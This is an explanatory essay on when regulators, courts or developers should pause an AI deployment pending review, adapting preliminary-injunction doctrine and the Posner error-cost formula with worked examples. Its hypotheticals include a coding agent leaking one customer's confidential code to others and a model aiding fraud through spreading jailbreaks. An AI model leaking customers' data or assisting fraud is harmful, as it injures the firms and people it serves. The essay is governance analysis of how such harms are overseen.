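# Standards for Pausing an AI Deployment Pending Review, Modeled on Injunction Law

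## What an interim halt is and how preliminary injunctions work

An interim halt is a temporary order or decision to stop or restrict an AI model or agent while someone reviews its risks. An agent is a model that acts through other software, for example by running code, sending messages or moving files. A halt usually follows a credible warning. Suppose an outside tester reports that a coding agent copies one customer's confidential source code into its work for others. Confirming or refuting the report will take weeks of testing, and thousands of firms are using the agent. A regulator, a court or the developer has to decide whether to leave it running, restrict it or stop it in the meantime.

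Full review is the later, complete inquiry that decides whether the deployment is acceptable. It may be a trial, an agency hearing or a technical assessment. An interim halt applies only until that inquiry ends, and it can be partial. Whoever orders it can limit the agent to certain customers, cut its internet access or restore an older version. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades developers' published policies for managing severe risks, quotes one developer that contemplates both "rolling back a model to a previous version" and withdrawing it.

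The decision can err by stopping a deployment that full review would have allowed (a wrongful halt) or by leaving in use one that full review would have stopped (a wrongful continuation). *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a study of how law allocates the power to interrupt dangerous systems, makes much the same distinction using the example of the red stop button beside an escalator. For more than twenty minutes in February 2026, riders at a Massachusetts station passed a man caught in an escalator without pressing the button, and he died ten days later. But pressing the button needlessly can also injure riders.

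Anyone can see the hazard with an escalator, but with an AI model the hazard is often what is in dispute. Both definitions therefore refer to the verdict of full review, not to what happens in the meantime. Leaving an agent running while it leaks code for six weeks is a wrongful continuation even if, by luck, no competitor reads it. The two errors also leave different evidence. Perez had two language models code about 1,400 incidents of AI harm, kept 1,213 of them, and found no stop in roughly 80 percent, which suggests that inaction is the usual response to harmful AI. The figure does not show how common wrongful halts are, because a collection of harms cannot include needlessly halted deployments.

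### The preliminary injunction

Courts ordinarily wait for each side's evidence before ordering anyone to do anything, but a defendant can sometimes do lasting damage before trial. *Temporary Blocks* (Goldberg, 2025) gives two examples: a former employee who threatens to publish a company's trade secrets, and a neighbor who plans to cut down a rare old tree on someone else's land. Money paid after the trial would not bring back the secrets or the tree. In such cases a court can issue a preliminary injunction, an order that binds a party until the court decides the merits, or substance, of the legal claim. A party that disobeys risks punishment for contempt of court.

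A preliminary injunction is unusual because it coerces a defendant before the court has decided whether the defendant is liable. Bray (2026), in *Preliminary Injunctions on a Blank Slate*, identifies three purposes that might justify this: preserving the remedies the court may want to use later, previewing the judge's thinking so that the parties settle, and bringing the final result forward. Bray regards the last as unnecessary, since a judge can hold the trial sooner, and treats preserving remedies as the main purpose. It is also the closest to the purpose of an interim halt on an AI system. If the coding agent has already given a firm's source code to its competitors, a final order forbidding disclosure would be useless.

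A preliminary injunction is a provisional ruling. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Lackey v. Stinnie* (2025) that a plaintiff who wins one has not won the case, because the court that granted it has found only that the plaintiff is likely to succeed. Justice Barrett repeated the point in a March 2026 concurrence, writing that the word "likely" is important because it marks the assessment as preliminary (excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, 2026).

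In the first days of an emergency, US courts can issue a temporary restraining order, which is faster and shorter than a preliminary injunction. Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, reproduced in the University of Iowa's *Title VIII. Provisional and Final Remedies (Rules 64-71)*, governs both. A preliminary injunction requires notice to the other side. A judge may issue a restraining order without notice, but only if sworn facts clearly show that immediate and irreparable injury will occur before the opponent can respond, and the applicant's lawyer explains any efforts to give notice or why notice should not be necessary. An order issued without notice lasts at most 14 days, unless the judge extends it for good cause or the opponent agrees to a longer period.

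The two orders have the same force, and courts usually apply the same criteria to both. They differ in speed, duration and the evidence behind them. Bray points out that very thin evidence might support an order for one day, and somewhat better evidence an order for ten or a hundred, with nothing special about the fourteenth day. Similarly, a single tester's report might justify switching off the coding agent overnight but fall far short of justifying a two-month withdrawal.

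### The four factors

Federal courts take their criteria from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), and a federal appeals court restated them in April 2026 in the Fourth Circuit's *American Federation of State, County and Municipal Employees v. Social Security Administration* (2026). Suppose that a software firm sues the developer of the coding agent and asks the court to stop the agent until trial. The court would consider four factors:

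1. Likely success on the merits: whether the plaintiff will probably win the case. The firm would have to show that it can probably prove both that the agent disclosed its code and that the disclosure was unlawful.
2. Irreparable harm: harm that a later decision or payment cannot undo. A competitor who has studied the firm's code cannot forget it, whereas a refund makes good a month of wrongly charged fees.
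3. Balance of hardships, which courts also call the balance of equities: the harm to the plaintiff without the order, set against the harm to the defendant with it. The firm's lost secrets weigh against the developer's lost sales.
4. Public interest: the effect on people outside the lawsuit. A halt would take the agent away from customers who use it to repair security flaws, and would protect other firms whose code may be leaking too.

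For a general-purpose model, the third and fourth factors overlap. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023), an analysis of copyright law and generative AI, notes that an injunction burdens the model's users as well as its provider, and that the amount of hardship depends on how much of the use is lawful. An order against the whole model also blocks lawful outputs, which the analysis counts as a harm to speech. The analysis mainly discusses final injunctions, but users lose the same outputs under a temporary order for as long as it lasts.

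Bray sorts the factors into the harm from withholding an injunction and the harm from granting one, a comparison that other legal scholars have written as a formula. Irreparable harm to the plaintiff falls in the first group, hardship to the defendant falls in the second, and the public interest can fall in either. On this view, when the aim is to preserve remedies, the merits matter only because they affect the probability that the harm is one the law would want to prevent. Current doctrine nonetheless treats the merits as a separate factor, and Bray thinks judges rely on it too heavily given how little they know at that stage. Judges can often predict what a party will do next week more easily than who will win at trial.

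### Who must prove, how strongly, and what

People arguing about whether there was "enough evidence" for a halt often confuse three things. The burden of proof determines who loses if the evidence is inadequate. The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be. The object of proof is the proposition that the evidence must support. All three appear in one sentence of a 1980 U.S. Supreme Court plurality opinion on benzene, a carcinogen. The plurality wrote that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the workplace-safety regulator, had to show, on substantial evidence, that long-term exposure at 10 parts per million more likely than not presented a significant risk of material health impairment. The agency bore the burden, the standard was "more likely than not", supported by substantial evidence, and the object was a significant risk, which requires much less than proof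 that benzene at that level had made anyone ill.

The party requesting a preliminary injunction bears the burden of justifying it. A similar rule applies in formal agency hearings under the Administrative Procedure Act, where whoever proposes an order must prove the case for it unless a statute provides otherwise. In *Greenwich Collieries* (1994), the U.S. Supreme Court treated the assignment of the burden as a matter of substantive law rather than a procedural detail, so Congress can place it elsewhere. The D.C. Circuit held in 1976 that under the federal pesticide statute, the burden of establishing safety stays on the manufacturer throughout, and the agency can suspend a product without establishing that it is unsafe.

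That choice matters more for AI than for most products, because the developer usually holds the logs and test results. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) describes lawsuits that stall over access to such material, and proposes that judges decide access disputes with a structured test built from existing rules on relevance, proportionality, necessity and cost. *Visible to the Court* (2026), a study of AI in US federal court opinions, adds that plaintiffs must explain a technically opaque system to judges and juries. If the software firm has the burden and no access to the agent's logs, its case may be weak for lack of evidence even if the agent is unsafe.

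To get a preliminary injunction, a plaintiff must make a "clear showing" that it is likely to meet the standard of proof that applies at trial, according to Skadden's *NLRB must satisfy traditional preliminary injunction standard* (2024), which quotes the Supreme Court. The usual civil standard at trial is a preponderance of the evidence, meaning more likely than not, as the U.S. Supreme Court's *E.M.D. Sales, Inc. v. Carrera* (2025) confirms. Suppose the current evidence makes it 45% probable that the coding agent leaks, and nothing else is in dispute. If full review will include a test that settles the question, the firm's chance of winning is also about 45%. If full review will produce no new evidence, the firm's chance is close to zero, because 45% falls short of a preponderance, whereas at 55% it would be almost certain to win. The likelihood of success therefore depends on what the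 review can uncover as well as on the current evidence.

Judges do not reason in numerical probabilities, and the Fourth Circuit has told them not to try. An earlier panel of that court had warned that a plaintiff's chances shrink when they must win on several independent issues. With a 75% chance on each of five issues, the chance of winning all five is about 24%. The full court disavowed this method. It doubted that judges gain anything by considering whether a chance is 75% or 80%, and noted that the panel had not dealt with issues whose outcomes affect one another. The arithmetic is correct when the issues are independent, but the court objected that judges can seldom supply the probabilities it requires.

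What a plaintiff has to prove can decide a case. *Visible to the Court* gives the example of discrimination suits in which the plaintiff must prove that the defendant intended to discriminate. Such a suit may fail despite strong evidence that an algorithm's results are biased, though the same evidence would support a claim based on unequal effects. Warnings about AI models raise a similar difficulty. A tester may prove that a model has a jailbreak, meaning a technique that gets it to do what its safeguards should block, but this doesn't show that the model adds risk beyond what people can already do with other available tools. Developers' own policies can also be vague about what would justify a pause. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes one that promises to pause development "when necessary" without specifying a trigger, so nobody outside the company could know what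 to prove.

### Where the comparison with a court is imperfect

A court weighing an injunction protects one party's claimed right against another's, while a regulator's whole job is to protect the public. The people at risk may be numerous, unidentified and unaware of the danger. Courts do consider outsiders under the public-interest factor, but Bray observes that they tend to give more weight to harms to the parties, partly because the parties write the briefs. A regulator's difficulty is more likely to be that nobody represents the customers who would lose the product.

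A regulator may also be unable to cite a violated law. Perez finds that Congress has enacted no general regime for stopping AI systems, and that state AI statutes require reporting, assessment or disclosure but do not authorize anyone to interrupt a system's operation. The order that led to the withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June 2026 was an export-control directive. Without a legal claim, there is no "success on the merits" to predict. The nearest equivalent is the probability that full review will find the deployment unacceptable, which means little until someone defines what is acceptable.

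It also matters who decides whether to order a halt. A judge hears disputes that others bring, while an agency may investigate, accuse and rule. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rejects Lower Standard For Preliminary Injunctions* (2024) explains that the National Labor Relations Board has authority to "bring, prosecute, and adjudicate" complaints against employers. But the Board must ask a court for a preliminary injunction, and in *Starbucks v. McKinney* (2024) the Supreme Court held that it must satisfy the same four factors as any other litigant. Lower courts had been applying a standard so deferential that, according to SCOTUSblog, they granted injunctions nearly every time the agency asked. If an agency can suspend a product by its own order, no independent judge may review that order until it is in force. A developer that assesses a warning about its own model has the opposite conflict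 of interest, because it bears the cost of halting while others may bear much of the harm if it doesn't halt.

Combining these roles also has advantages. A regulator can employ engineers, demand tests and revise its decision as results come in, while a judge depends largely on what the opposing sides choose to present. But a preliminary injunction is meant to end with the court's final judgment, whereas a halt outside court has an intended end only if someone sets one. Perez examined forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Seven contained binding requirements on stopping, and none fully specified how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve during it, or when operation may resume.

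## Calculating when to halt from the cost of each error

Courts can list the four factors without explaining how to combine them. Law professor John Leubsdorf proposed a way to combine them in a 1978 article, *The Standard for Preliminary Injunctions*. According to *Burying (With Kindness) the Felicific Calculus of Civil Procedure* (Mullenix, 1987), Leubsdorf found that courts stated the test in many inconsistent ways, had little reason for preferring one version to another, and often reached results that had little to do with the version they chose.

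Leubsdorf argued that because a judge who rules before trial will sometimes be wrong, the judge should compare the expected loss from each possible mistake, counting only losses that the final judgment can't repair. The expected loss from granting an injunction is the chance that the defendant will win at trial, multiplied by the irreparable loss the injunction would cause the defendant. The expected loss from refusing one is the chance that the plaintiff will win, multiplied by the irreparable loss the plaintiff would suffer without it. The judge should choose the option with the smaller expected loss.

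To illustrate the method, Leubsdorf imagined a welfare claimant who says an agency owes him another $20 a month. With that money he could buy food in bulk, which would raise his purchasing power by $32 a month. Judgment is five months away, so the agency has $100 at stake and the claimant has $160. Neither could recover the loss later, because the claimant is too poor to repay the agency and the agency is immune from claims for past months. The judge gives the claimant a 40% chance of winning. The expected cost is $60 (60% of $100) for granting the injunction and $64 (40% of $160) for refusing it, so the judge should grant it even though the claimant will probably lose. Leubsdorf thought a judge relying on intuition might well decide the other way.

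### Posner's formula

Eight years later, Posner (1986), in *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited*, put the method into algebra. Richard Posner was a federal appeals judge on the Seventh Circuit, and the case concerned surgical staplers. Hospital Products, a small manufacturer, had told dealers that American Hospital Supply, a giant distributor, could no longer sell its staplers. The distributor sued for breach of contract, and a trial judge ordered the manufacturer to respect the contract until trial. Posner's court upheld the order. A judge should grant a preliminary injunction, Posner wrote, only if

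P × Hp > (1 − P) × Hd

P is the probability that the plaintiff will win at trial. Hp is the irreparable harm to the plaintiff if the judge refuses the injunction, and Hd is the irreparable harm to the defendant if the judge grants it. Posner added any harm to third parties to Hp or Hd, depending on which side it supported. For example, Hospital Products argued that the injunction would weaken competition among hospital suppliers, and Posner treated this as a claim that Hd was larger.

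The stapler case also shows which harms belong in the formula. Hospital Products objected that the distributor had proved only a handful of lost sales. Posner replied that the distributor had gone to court quickly to avoid such losses, so the relevant harm was the loss the injunction had prevented. That loss was irreparable mainly because Hospital Products was insolvent and might never pay damages. The distributor had posted a $5 million bond, from which Hospital Products could recover its losses if it won. The bond made much of Hospital Products' potential harm reparable and so reduced Hd.

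Posner did not assign numbers to any of the three quantities. He wrote that the formula was "not offered as a new legal standard" and only summarized how the familiar factors fit together.

### The break-even probability

When Posner's formula is applied to an interim halt, P is the chance that full review will condemn the deployment, Hp is the harm from wrongly continuing it, and Hd is the harm from wrongly halting it. The formula is then the error-cost rule: halt if the expected harm from wrongly continuing exceeds the expected harm from wrongly halting.

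The break-even probability is the value of P at which the two sides are equal. Multiplying out the right-hand side gives P × Hp = Hd − P × Hd. Collecting the terms that contain P gives P × (Hp + Hd) = Hd, and therefore

P = Hd / (Hp + Hd)

The decision-maker should halt the deployment above this value and let it continue below it. The value depends only on the ratio of the two costs.

| Cost of wrongful continuation : cost of wrongful halt | Calculation | Break-even probability |
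|---|---|---|
| 1:4 | 4 / (1 + 4) | 80% |
| 1:1 | 1 / (1 + 1) | 50% |
| 9:1 | 1 / (9 + 1) | 10% |

In Leubsdorf's example the break-even probability is 100 / (160 + 100), or about 38%, so a 40% chance of winning was enough. "More likely than not" is the right threshold only when the two errors do equal harm. Posner used it as a fallback in the stapler case, reasoning that if the court had no basis for ranking the harms, it would have to treat them as equal, and the distributor would need a better than 50% chance of winning. A regulator who halts a model only when danger is more likely than not is in effect assuming that wrongful halts do as much harm as wrongful continuations.

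### An example with an AI model

Suppose a tester warns that a widely used model is helping criminals commit fraud. If the warning is right, continued use would do $4 million of harm a day. A halt would prevent only half of this, because many criminals would switch to other models. A halt would also cost $1 million a day in lost benefits to customers and the developer. A full review would take 30 days.

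Wrongful continuation costs $60 million, which is $2 million of preventable harm a day for 30 days. A wrongful halt costs $30 million. Halting therefore has the lower expected cost when the probability that the model will fail full review is above 30 / (60 + 30), or 33%. If the regulator puts that probability at 40%, the expected cost is $24 million for continuing (40% of $60 million) and $18 million for halting (60% of $30 million), so the regulator should halt the model.

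A halt can prevent only the harm that depends on this particular model, and half of the $4 million in harm would occur during a halt anyway. Using the full amount would overstate the cost of wrongful continuation at $120 million, twice the correct figure, and lower the break-even probability to 20%. Estimates of added risk therefore matter as much as estimates of total harm.

### Benefits lost when a halt is justified

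The 33% figure depends on the assumption that the $1 million a day in lost benefits counts only if full review later clears the model.

In a lawsuit there is a good reason for this. Bray explains that if the plaintiff wins, the defendant's costs may simply be the costs of following the law, which should not weigh against the injunction. *Rules, Standards, and Such* (Clermont, 2020) likewise counts only harms to legal rights. A company that has been selling copies of a rival's patented machine has no right to those sales, so it cannot complain that an injunction ended them a few months early.

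A regulator may have to count the benefits lost during a halt whether or not the model proves harmful. Customers who use it for bookkeeping lose its help in either case, and they have broken no law. If the regulator counts these losses, a halt costs $1 million a day for certain and prevents $2 million of harm a day with probability P. It is worthwhile only if P × $2 million exceeds $1 million, so the break-even probability rises from 33% to 50%.

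The regulator can get the same answer by entering net harm in the original formula. A justified halt prevents $2 million of harm a day but gives up $1 million of benefits, so wrongly continuing costs a net $1 million a day. A wrongful halt also costs $1 million a day, and because the two costs are equal, the formula gives 50%.

The disagreement grows as halts become more expensive. If halting the model cost $3 million a day, the formula would give a break-even probability of 60%. But the halt would cost more than the harm it prevented even if the warning were correct, so a regulator who counted all the benefits would never order one.

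Neither method of counting suits every benefit. If full review finds the product unlawful, the developer's profits from it deserve little weight, but its customers were doing legitimate bookkeeping throughout. Suppose profits and customer benefits each make up half of the $1 million. If the regulator counts customer benefits in both cases, and profits only when the halt turns out to be wrongful, the break-even probability is 40%. Legal writers also disagree about third parties. Posner included any harm to them, whereas Clermont suggests that their interests may count only if the law governing the final decision makes them relevant.

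With these numbers, if P is between 33% and 50%, two officials could agree on every fact and still disagree about whether to halt the model. A regulator should therefore state which benefits it has counted, and in which cases.

### When the length of the review matters

In the example, each cost grows by a fixed amount per day. If the review lasts T days, wrongful continuation costs $2 million × T and a wrongful halt costs $1 million × T. T cancels out of the break-even formula, so the answer is 33% for a review of any length. T also cancels if the regulator counts benefits in both cases.

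With a longer review, more money depends on the decision to halt or continue. When P is 40%, halting saves an expected $6 million over 30 days and $18 million over 90. Each extra day also adds to the cost of a wrong decision in either direction, which is a good reason to pay for a faster review. But the length of the review alone doesn't change which choice is better.

Length affects the decision when the costs do not grow steadily together. The table varies the example in three ways, using the original formula.

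| How the costs accumulate | 10-day review | 20-day review | 30-day review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both costs are the same every day | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| A halt also has a one-off cost of $15 million | 56% | 47% | 43% |
| The daily harm doubles every 10 days | 33% | 25% | 18% |
| The daily cost of a halt doubles every 10 days | 33% | 43% | 54% |

A halt has a one-off cost if customers have to move their work to another system as soon as it begins. This makes short halts hard to justify, because they incur the whole cost but prevent only a few days of harm. Daily harm might double as news of a jailbreak spreads among criminals, and the daily cost of a halt might double as backlogs build up and customers start to miss their own deadlines.

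The contract in the stapler case allowed several more annual renewals, so the injunction could in theory have lasted for years. Posner warned the trial judge that the balance of harms might change in that time.

These calculations treat the decision as a single choice that lasts until the review ends, but whoever orders a halt can usually reconsider. Eric Brooks (2023) argues that this chance to reconsider, rather than uncertainty, distinguishes a preliminary hearing. Courts should therefore weigh both the merits and each choice's option value, meaning the value of the later choices it keeps open.

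Option value can reverse the result. Suppose that P is 50% in the version of the example with the one-off cost of $15 million. The break-even probability for a 30-day review is 43%, so the regulator should halt the model. But if a test due in 10 days will settle the question, the regulator is choosing only for those 10 days, for which the break-even probability is 56%. Waiting for the test has an expected cost of $10 million, and halting at once has an expected cost of $12.5 million. The regulator should therefore wait, and halt the model if it fails the test.

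The calculation also depends on how the evidence will arrive. Bray observes that courts often learn more about a new regulation by letting it operate, at least against some people, than by blocking it for everyone. Some faults in AI models may likewise appear only in ordinary use. If the regulator can learn about the danger only by observing customers, a complete halt delays the evidence and so lasts longer. If testers can reproduce the fault in a laboratory, a halt doesn't cause this delay.

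### The charge of false precision

Mullenix called Posner's attempt to quantify civil procedure "an abomination in theory and practice". The "felicific calculus" in her title was Jeremy Bentham's scheme for calculating happiness, and she thought Posner was repeating Bentham's mistake of presenting guesses as measurements.

Mullenix used Leubsdorf's own example against him. If the claimant's chance of winning is 38% instead of 40%, his expected loss falls to $60.80 and the agency's rises to $62, so the judge should refuse the injunction. No judge can distinguish a 40% chance from a 38% chance. Insurers can estimate probabilities from hundreds of similar events, she argued, but every lawsuit is different. The claimant can just as easily change the result by adjusting the values. If he says that the bulk food is worth $35 a month to him, he gets the injunction even with a 38% chance of winning.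 Mullenix warned that litigants could in effect bid for injunctions by placing higher values on their claims.

Sensitivity near the break-even point matters less than she suggested, because the two choices have almost the same expected cost there and choosing the wrong one adds little. At 38%, the judge who wrongly grants the welfare claimant's injunction adds $1.20 to the expected loss. In the fraud example, a regulator who halts the model when P is 30% adds $3 million to the expected cost, while one who lets it continue when P is 70% adds $33 million. The formula is most useful for avoiding the second kind of mistake, and rough estimates are enough for that. This holds only if the estimates of harm are roughly right. If the true harm is ten times the estimate, the wrong choice will be very expensive even though the two options appear to be tied.

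Her concern about values is harder to answer, especially for AI. A developer can document its lost revenue to the dollar, but nobody has comparable records for frauds that a halt would prevent. Mullenix quotes a warning from the legal scholar Laurence Tribe that easily measured quantities tend to dwarf the rest. Leaving the frauds out because they are hard to count would amount to valuing them at zero. If a regulator writes down all the figures, including the doubtful ones, others can at least challenge them.

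Mullenix also argued that assigning dollar values to irreparable harm is contradictory, because if a judge can put a price on the harm, damages must be an adequate remedy. But a person may be able to calculate a loss exactly and still be unable to recover it. The welfare claimant could not sue the agency for past months, and the stapler distributor's opponent was insolvent.

Clermont responds to this line of criticism that the formula "does not require numerical analysis". In his view, it shows which considerations matter and how they interact, and a judge can use it with rough estimates.

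Douglas Laycock, a scholar of legal remedies whom Bray quotes, thought the formula was helpful because it specified how the factors relate, but misleading because a single number can't represent a factor such as irreparable harm, which is a range of possible developments, each with its own probability. He suggested that judges think in terms such as strong case or weak case, and severe harm or some harm.

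A range still has an average, though, and the formula should use it. Suppose that if the fraud warning is right, there is a 90% chance that a halt would prevent $0.5 million of harm a day and a 10% chance that it would prevent $15.5 million. The average is $2 million, so the break-even probability is still 33%. A regulator who used only the most likely figure, $0.5 million, would get 67%. Laycock's point is a good argument against relying on a single best guess, but not against calculating. Clermont reports that Lichtman (2002), in *Uncertainty and the Standard for Preliminary Relief*, also wanted the formula to reflect uncertainty about the harms, and notes that this would make it more complicated.

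### Discretion and the response of the courts

Judge Swygert dissented from Posner's decision. He pointed out that the majority never assigned a number to P, Hp or Hd, and asked why anyone should bother with a formula that supposedly added nothing to the law. He thought preliminary injunctions called for flexible judgment, and the formula offered busy trial judges "a seductive but deceptive security".

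Yet Swygert reached his own conclusion by similar reasoning. He thought the harms to the two companies were at most equal, so under the court's earlier precedent the distributor had to show that it was more likely than not to win. He would have reversed the injunction because he considered the contract dispute too close to call, partly because the distributor had withheld $3.4 million for staplers already shipped and might have repudiated the contract first. Posner was willing to assume equal harms too, but he thought the distributor's case was strong. They disagreed on the result largely because they disagreed about the value of P. Even without numbers, the formula adds to a list of factors by making it easier to see exactly where judges disagree.

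Mullenix followed the formula through later cases in the same circuit. In *Lawson Products v. Avnet* (1986), the appeals court accepted it as a useful shorthand, but warned that it could give a false impression of precision and called the final decision "in a real sense intuitive". In *MidCon v. Freeport-McMoRan*, a pipeline company asked a trial court to block a hostile takeover. The judge found the harms roughly equal, called the company's case "a long shot" and refused. Another trial judge refused an injunction in *Nagy v. Custom Hoists*, where the harms were again roughly equal and he thought the plaintiffs' chances "rather low". Mullenix concluded that the judges had quantified nothing, and that apart from a scientific appearance "nothing has changed". That conclusion is hard to reconcile with her warning in the same article that preliminary injunction law would never be the same.

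The two trial decisions can also be read as competent uses of the formula. If the harms are equal, the break-even probability is 50%, and a long shot is below that whatever its exact value. The judge in *Nagy* thought the formula's main virtue was that it requires courts to assess every factor instead of deciding based on only one or two.

Will, a district judge sitting with the appeals court, was more concerned about discretion in *Ball Memorial Hospital, Inc. v. Mutual Hospital Insurance*. He noted the criticism that the formula and the stricter appellate review that came with it were "virtually abolishing" the trial judge's customary discretion. He wrote, "If it ain't broke, don't fix it," and doubted that the formula would have improved the trial judge's careful opinion in the case before him. He suspected it would have been a distraction.

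This complaint combines two issues, because a method for weighing errors does not determine how closely a higher court should check the result. Posner wrote that an appeals court should reverse only if it was strongly convinced that the trial judge had exceeded the permissible bounds of judgment, but Swygert accused him of deciding the case afresh.

Clermont argues that if the formula identifies the correct result, a judge who demands discretion to depart from it is demanding authority to be wrong. He also thinks the looseness of the usual balancing helps explain how courts came to misuse preliminary injunctions against labor unions and civil rights activists.

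Clermont thinks comparing expected costs is the best form of the test. He calls it a "true balancing test", meaning one that lists all the relevant considerations, estimates them on a common scale and compares the totals. He argues that even rough estimates encourage judges to discipline their thinking and give appeals courts and the public something to check. This argument is at least as strong for a regulator, who can employ people to make the estimates and publish them with the decision. But it assumes that the decision-maker has included the right costs, and the dispute over lost benefits shows how much the result can depend on which costs are included.

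Courts have been less enthusiastic about this approach. Massachusetts's highest court adopted Leubsdorf's theory in 1980, but the Seventh Circuit returned to balancing the four factors in 1992, and the Supreme Court's 2008 test in *Winter* has no formula.

### Economic refinements

Lichtman (2007), in *Irreparable Benefits*, would have the formula also count the gain that the wrong party irreversibly keeps after each error. Brooks and Schwartz (2005), in *Legal Uncertainty, Economic Efficiency, and the Preliminary Injunction Doctrine*, went further and proposed replacing Leubsdorf and Posner's goal of protecting legal rights from mistaken rulings with the goal of encouraging efficient conduct while a dispute is pending. They argue that people whose rights are uncertain enjoy the full benefit of what they do, but discount the harm to others by the chance that their conduct will turn out to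 be within their rights.

In *Interlocutory Remedies* (2016), Richard Brooks describes a seller who must spend $70 to deliver goods worth $100 to a buyer who has already paid (dollars added here). Delivery is worthwhile. But if there is only a 50% chance that the law obliges the seller to deliver, the expected damages for refusing are $50. That is less than the $70 the seller would save, so the seller refuses.

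According to Leubsdorf's *Preliminary Injunctions* (2007), Brooks and Schwartz propose that courts grant an injunction to any plaintiff who has some claim on the merits and posts a bond covering the defendant's damages. For example, a buyer with an injunction would receive goods worth $100 and have a 50% chance of owing the seller $70, for an expected value of $65. Without one, the buyer could expect only $50 in damages. The buyer would therefore request the injunction, and the seller would deliver.

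The buyer would make the same choice with only a 10% chance of winning, since the injunction would then be worth $37 and the claim for damages $10. In this example, the buyer gains from an injunction whenever the goods are worth more than they cost to deliver, regardless of the probability of winning. A court following the traditional approach would refuse the injunction because damages could compensate the buyer. Leubsdorf replied that courts should continue to consider the merits and the irreparable injury to each side's rights, and Clermont finds his rebuttal convincing.

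The proposal would be difficult to apply to most warnings about AI models. In the example, only the legal right is uncertain, and everyone knows what the goods are worth. With an AI model, people often disagree about whether the harm exists. The efficient choice then depends on the expected harm, and therefore on its probability. In the fraud example, it is efficient to halt the model only if P × $2 million exceeds $1 million, so P must again exceed 50%. There may also be no plaintiff able to post a bond on behalf of everyone the model might harm.

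Suppose a developer earns $1 million a day from a model that does $1.5 million of harm a day, and expects a 50% chance of having to pay for that harm. Its expected liability is $750,000 a day, so it expects to make money by keeping the model running. A developer's decision to continue is therefore weak evidence that the model's benefits exceed its harms.

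## Choosing between a sliding scale and fixed minimum requirements

Under the error-cost rule, a risk of severe harm can make up for a weak case. US courts disagree about whether judges may allow this. Some use a sliding scale, in which a stronger showing on one factor makes up for a weaker showing on another. Others require a minimum showing on each of the four factors, so a plaintiff with a 30% chance of winning gets no injunction, however much it stands to lose. They disagree mostly about how to read the Supreme Court's 2008 decision in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council*.

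### Winter and the word "likely"

The US Navy planned 14 training exercises off southern California to practice finding submarines with sonar. The sonar sends pulses of sound through waters where at least 37 species of marine mammals live. An environmental group sued, arguing that the sonar could permanently deafen whales and that the Navy should have prepared a full environmental impact statement. The Navy replied that it had used sonar there for 40 years without one documented injury. But the appeals court counted 564 predicted physical injuries and about 170,000 predicted disturbances of behavior in the Navy's own assessment. The Navy said these estimates erred on the side of caution.

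The trial judge let the exercises continue under six restrictions, and the Navy contested two of them. One required ships to switch off sonar when a marine mammal came within 2,200 yards, rather than the 200 yards the Navy had accepted. The other required a 75% cut in sonar power when layers of warm and cold water made submarines harder to detect.

The lower courts had required a plaintiff with a strong case to show only a "possibility" of irreparable harm. The U.S. Supreme Court called this too lenient and held that irreparable harm must be likely. Chief Justice Roberts also wrote in the Court's opinion that a plaintiff "must establish" each of the four factors, and later courts have relied on those two words to impose fixed minimums. But the Court did not need those words to decide the case. It lifted the two restrictions because the Navy's need for realistic training plainly outweighed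 the harm to the plaintiffs, and it never ruled on whether the plaintiffs were likely to succeed.

The Court required less proof of harm to the Navy. The appeals court had dismissed the officers' fears about training as speculative because the Navy had never operated under the restrictions. Roberts answered that this is almost always the case when an order would change a defendant's conduct, and that the Navy did not have to wait for its training to fail before challenging the restrictions. A developer facing the first halt of a widely used model could make the same argument about its customers' losses. But it could not expect the same deference, because the Court was deferring to military judgment.

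Justice Breyer would also have lifted the two contested restrictions, partly because nobody had estimated how much harm the other four would prevent, so he could not tell how much more the contested two would prevent. The same estimate can be missing when a developer has already installed a filter or blocked some users. The relevant harm is then whatever would continue despite those measures.

Justice Ginsburg wrote in dissent that courts had long evaluated such claims on a sliding scale, and that the Court had "never rejected that formulation" and was not doing so now. She thought flexibility mattered especially in this case because agencies use impact statements to discover environmental harm. Plaintiffs who sue because an agency never prepared one may have a strong legal claim but little proof of harm. The same problem arises when a developer skips a required safety test. If a court insists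 on proof of likely harm, the developer benefits from having skipped the test.

Challengers of a new model might also cite Roberts's remark that the Navy was not starting "a new type of activity with completely unknown effects". The remark supports them only modestly, because it concerned a statute meant to make agencies gather information before they act.

### The "serious questions" test

Three years later, the Ninth Circuit preserved part of the sliding scale in *Alliance for the Wild Rockies v. Cottrell* (2011). A wildfire had burned about 27,000 acres in and around a national forest in Montana. Almost two years later, the Forest Service declared an emergency so that loggers could take dead and dying trees from 1,652 acres without waiting for administrative appeals. An environmental group sued, but the trial judge cited *Winter* and refused an injunction in a brief order. The contractor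 cut about 49% of the planned timber before winter stopped the work.

The appeals court reversed. It held that a plaintiff who raises "serious questions going to the merits" can get a preliminary injunction if the balance of hardships tips sharply in its favor. The plaintiff must still show that irreparable harm is likely and that the injunction is in the public interest, so the test relaxes only the merits requirement.

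The Forest Service had justified declaring an emergency mainly by the money it would lose through delay, which it estimated at up to $16,000, or $70,000 if nobody bid for the timber. The Ninth Circuit observed that if the chance of receiving no bids were 10%, the $70,000 loss would amount to only $7,000. The court was calculating an expected cost, although it did not adopt Posner's formula.

Judge Mosman, a trial judge sitting with the panel, explained why he would relax the merits requirement but not the harm requirement. Early in a case, the two sides often agree about what will happen without an injunction, as they did here in agreeing that loggers would cut more than 1,600 acres. But they are often guessing about the facts that will decide who wins. Mosman thought a judge can usually tell whether a case raises serious questions, but often can't tell who is likely to win.

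With AI models, the situation is often reversed. Everyone may agree that a coding agent must not leak customers' secrets but disagree about whether it does. In such cases, Mosman's reasoning also supports relaxing the harm requirement, but *Winter* does not allow that.

### How the federal courts divide

Lynch (2023), in *Preliminary Injunctions in Public Law*, counted the federal appeals courts that had taken a position on this choice. The Second, Seventh and Ninth Circuits had kept flexible tests for preliminary injunctions, and the Third had kept one for stays, which suspend a judgment during an appeal. The Fourth and Tenth had adopted fixed minimum requirements, the Tenth over a dissent in a 2016 case about oil and gas leases. The First Circuit left the issue undecided in 2021 because the plaintiffs would have lost under either test.

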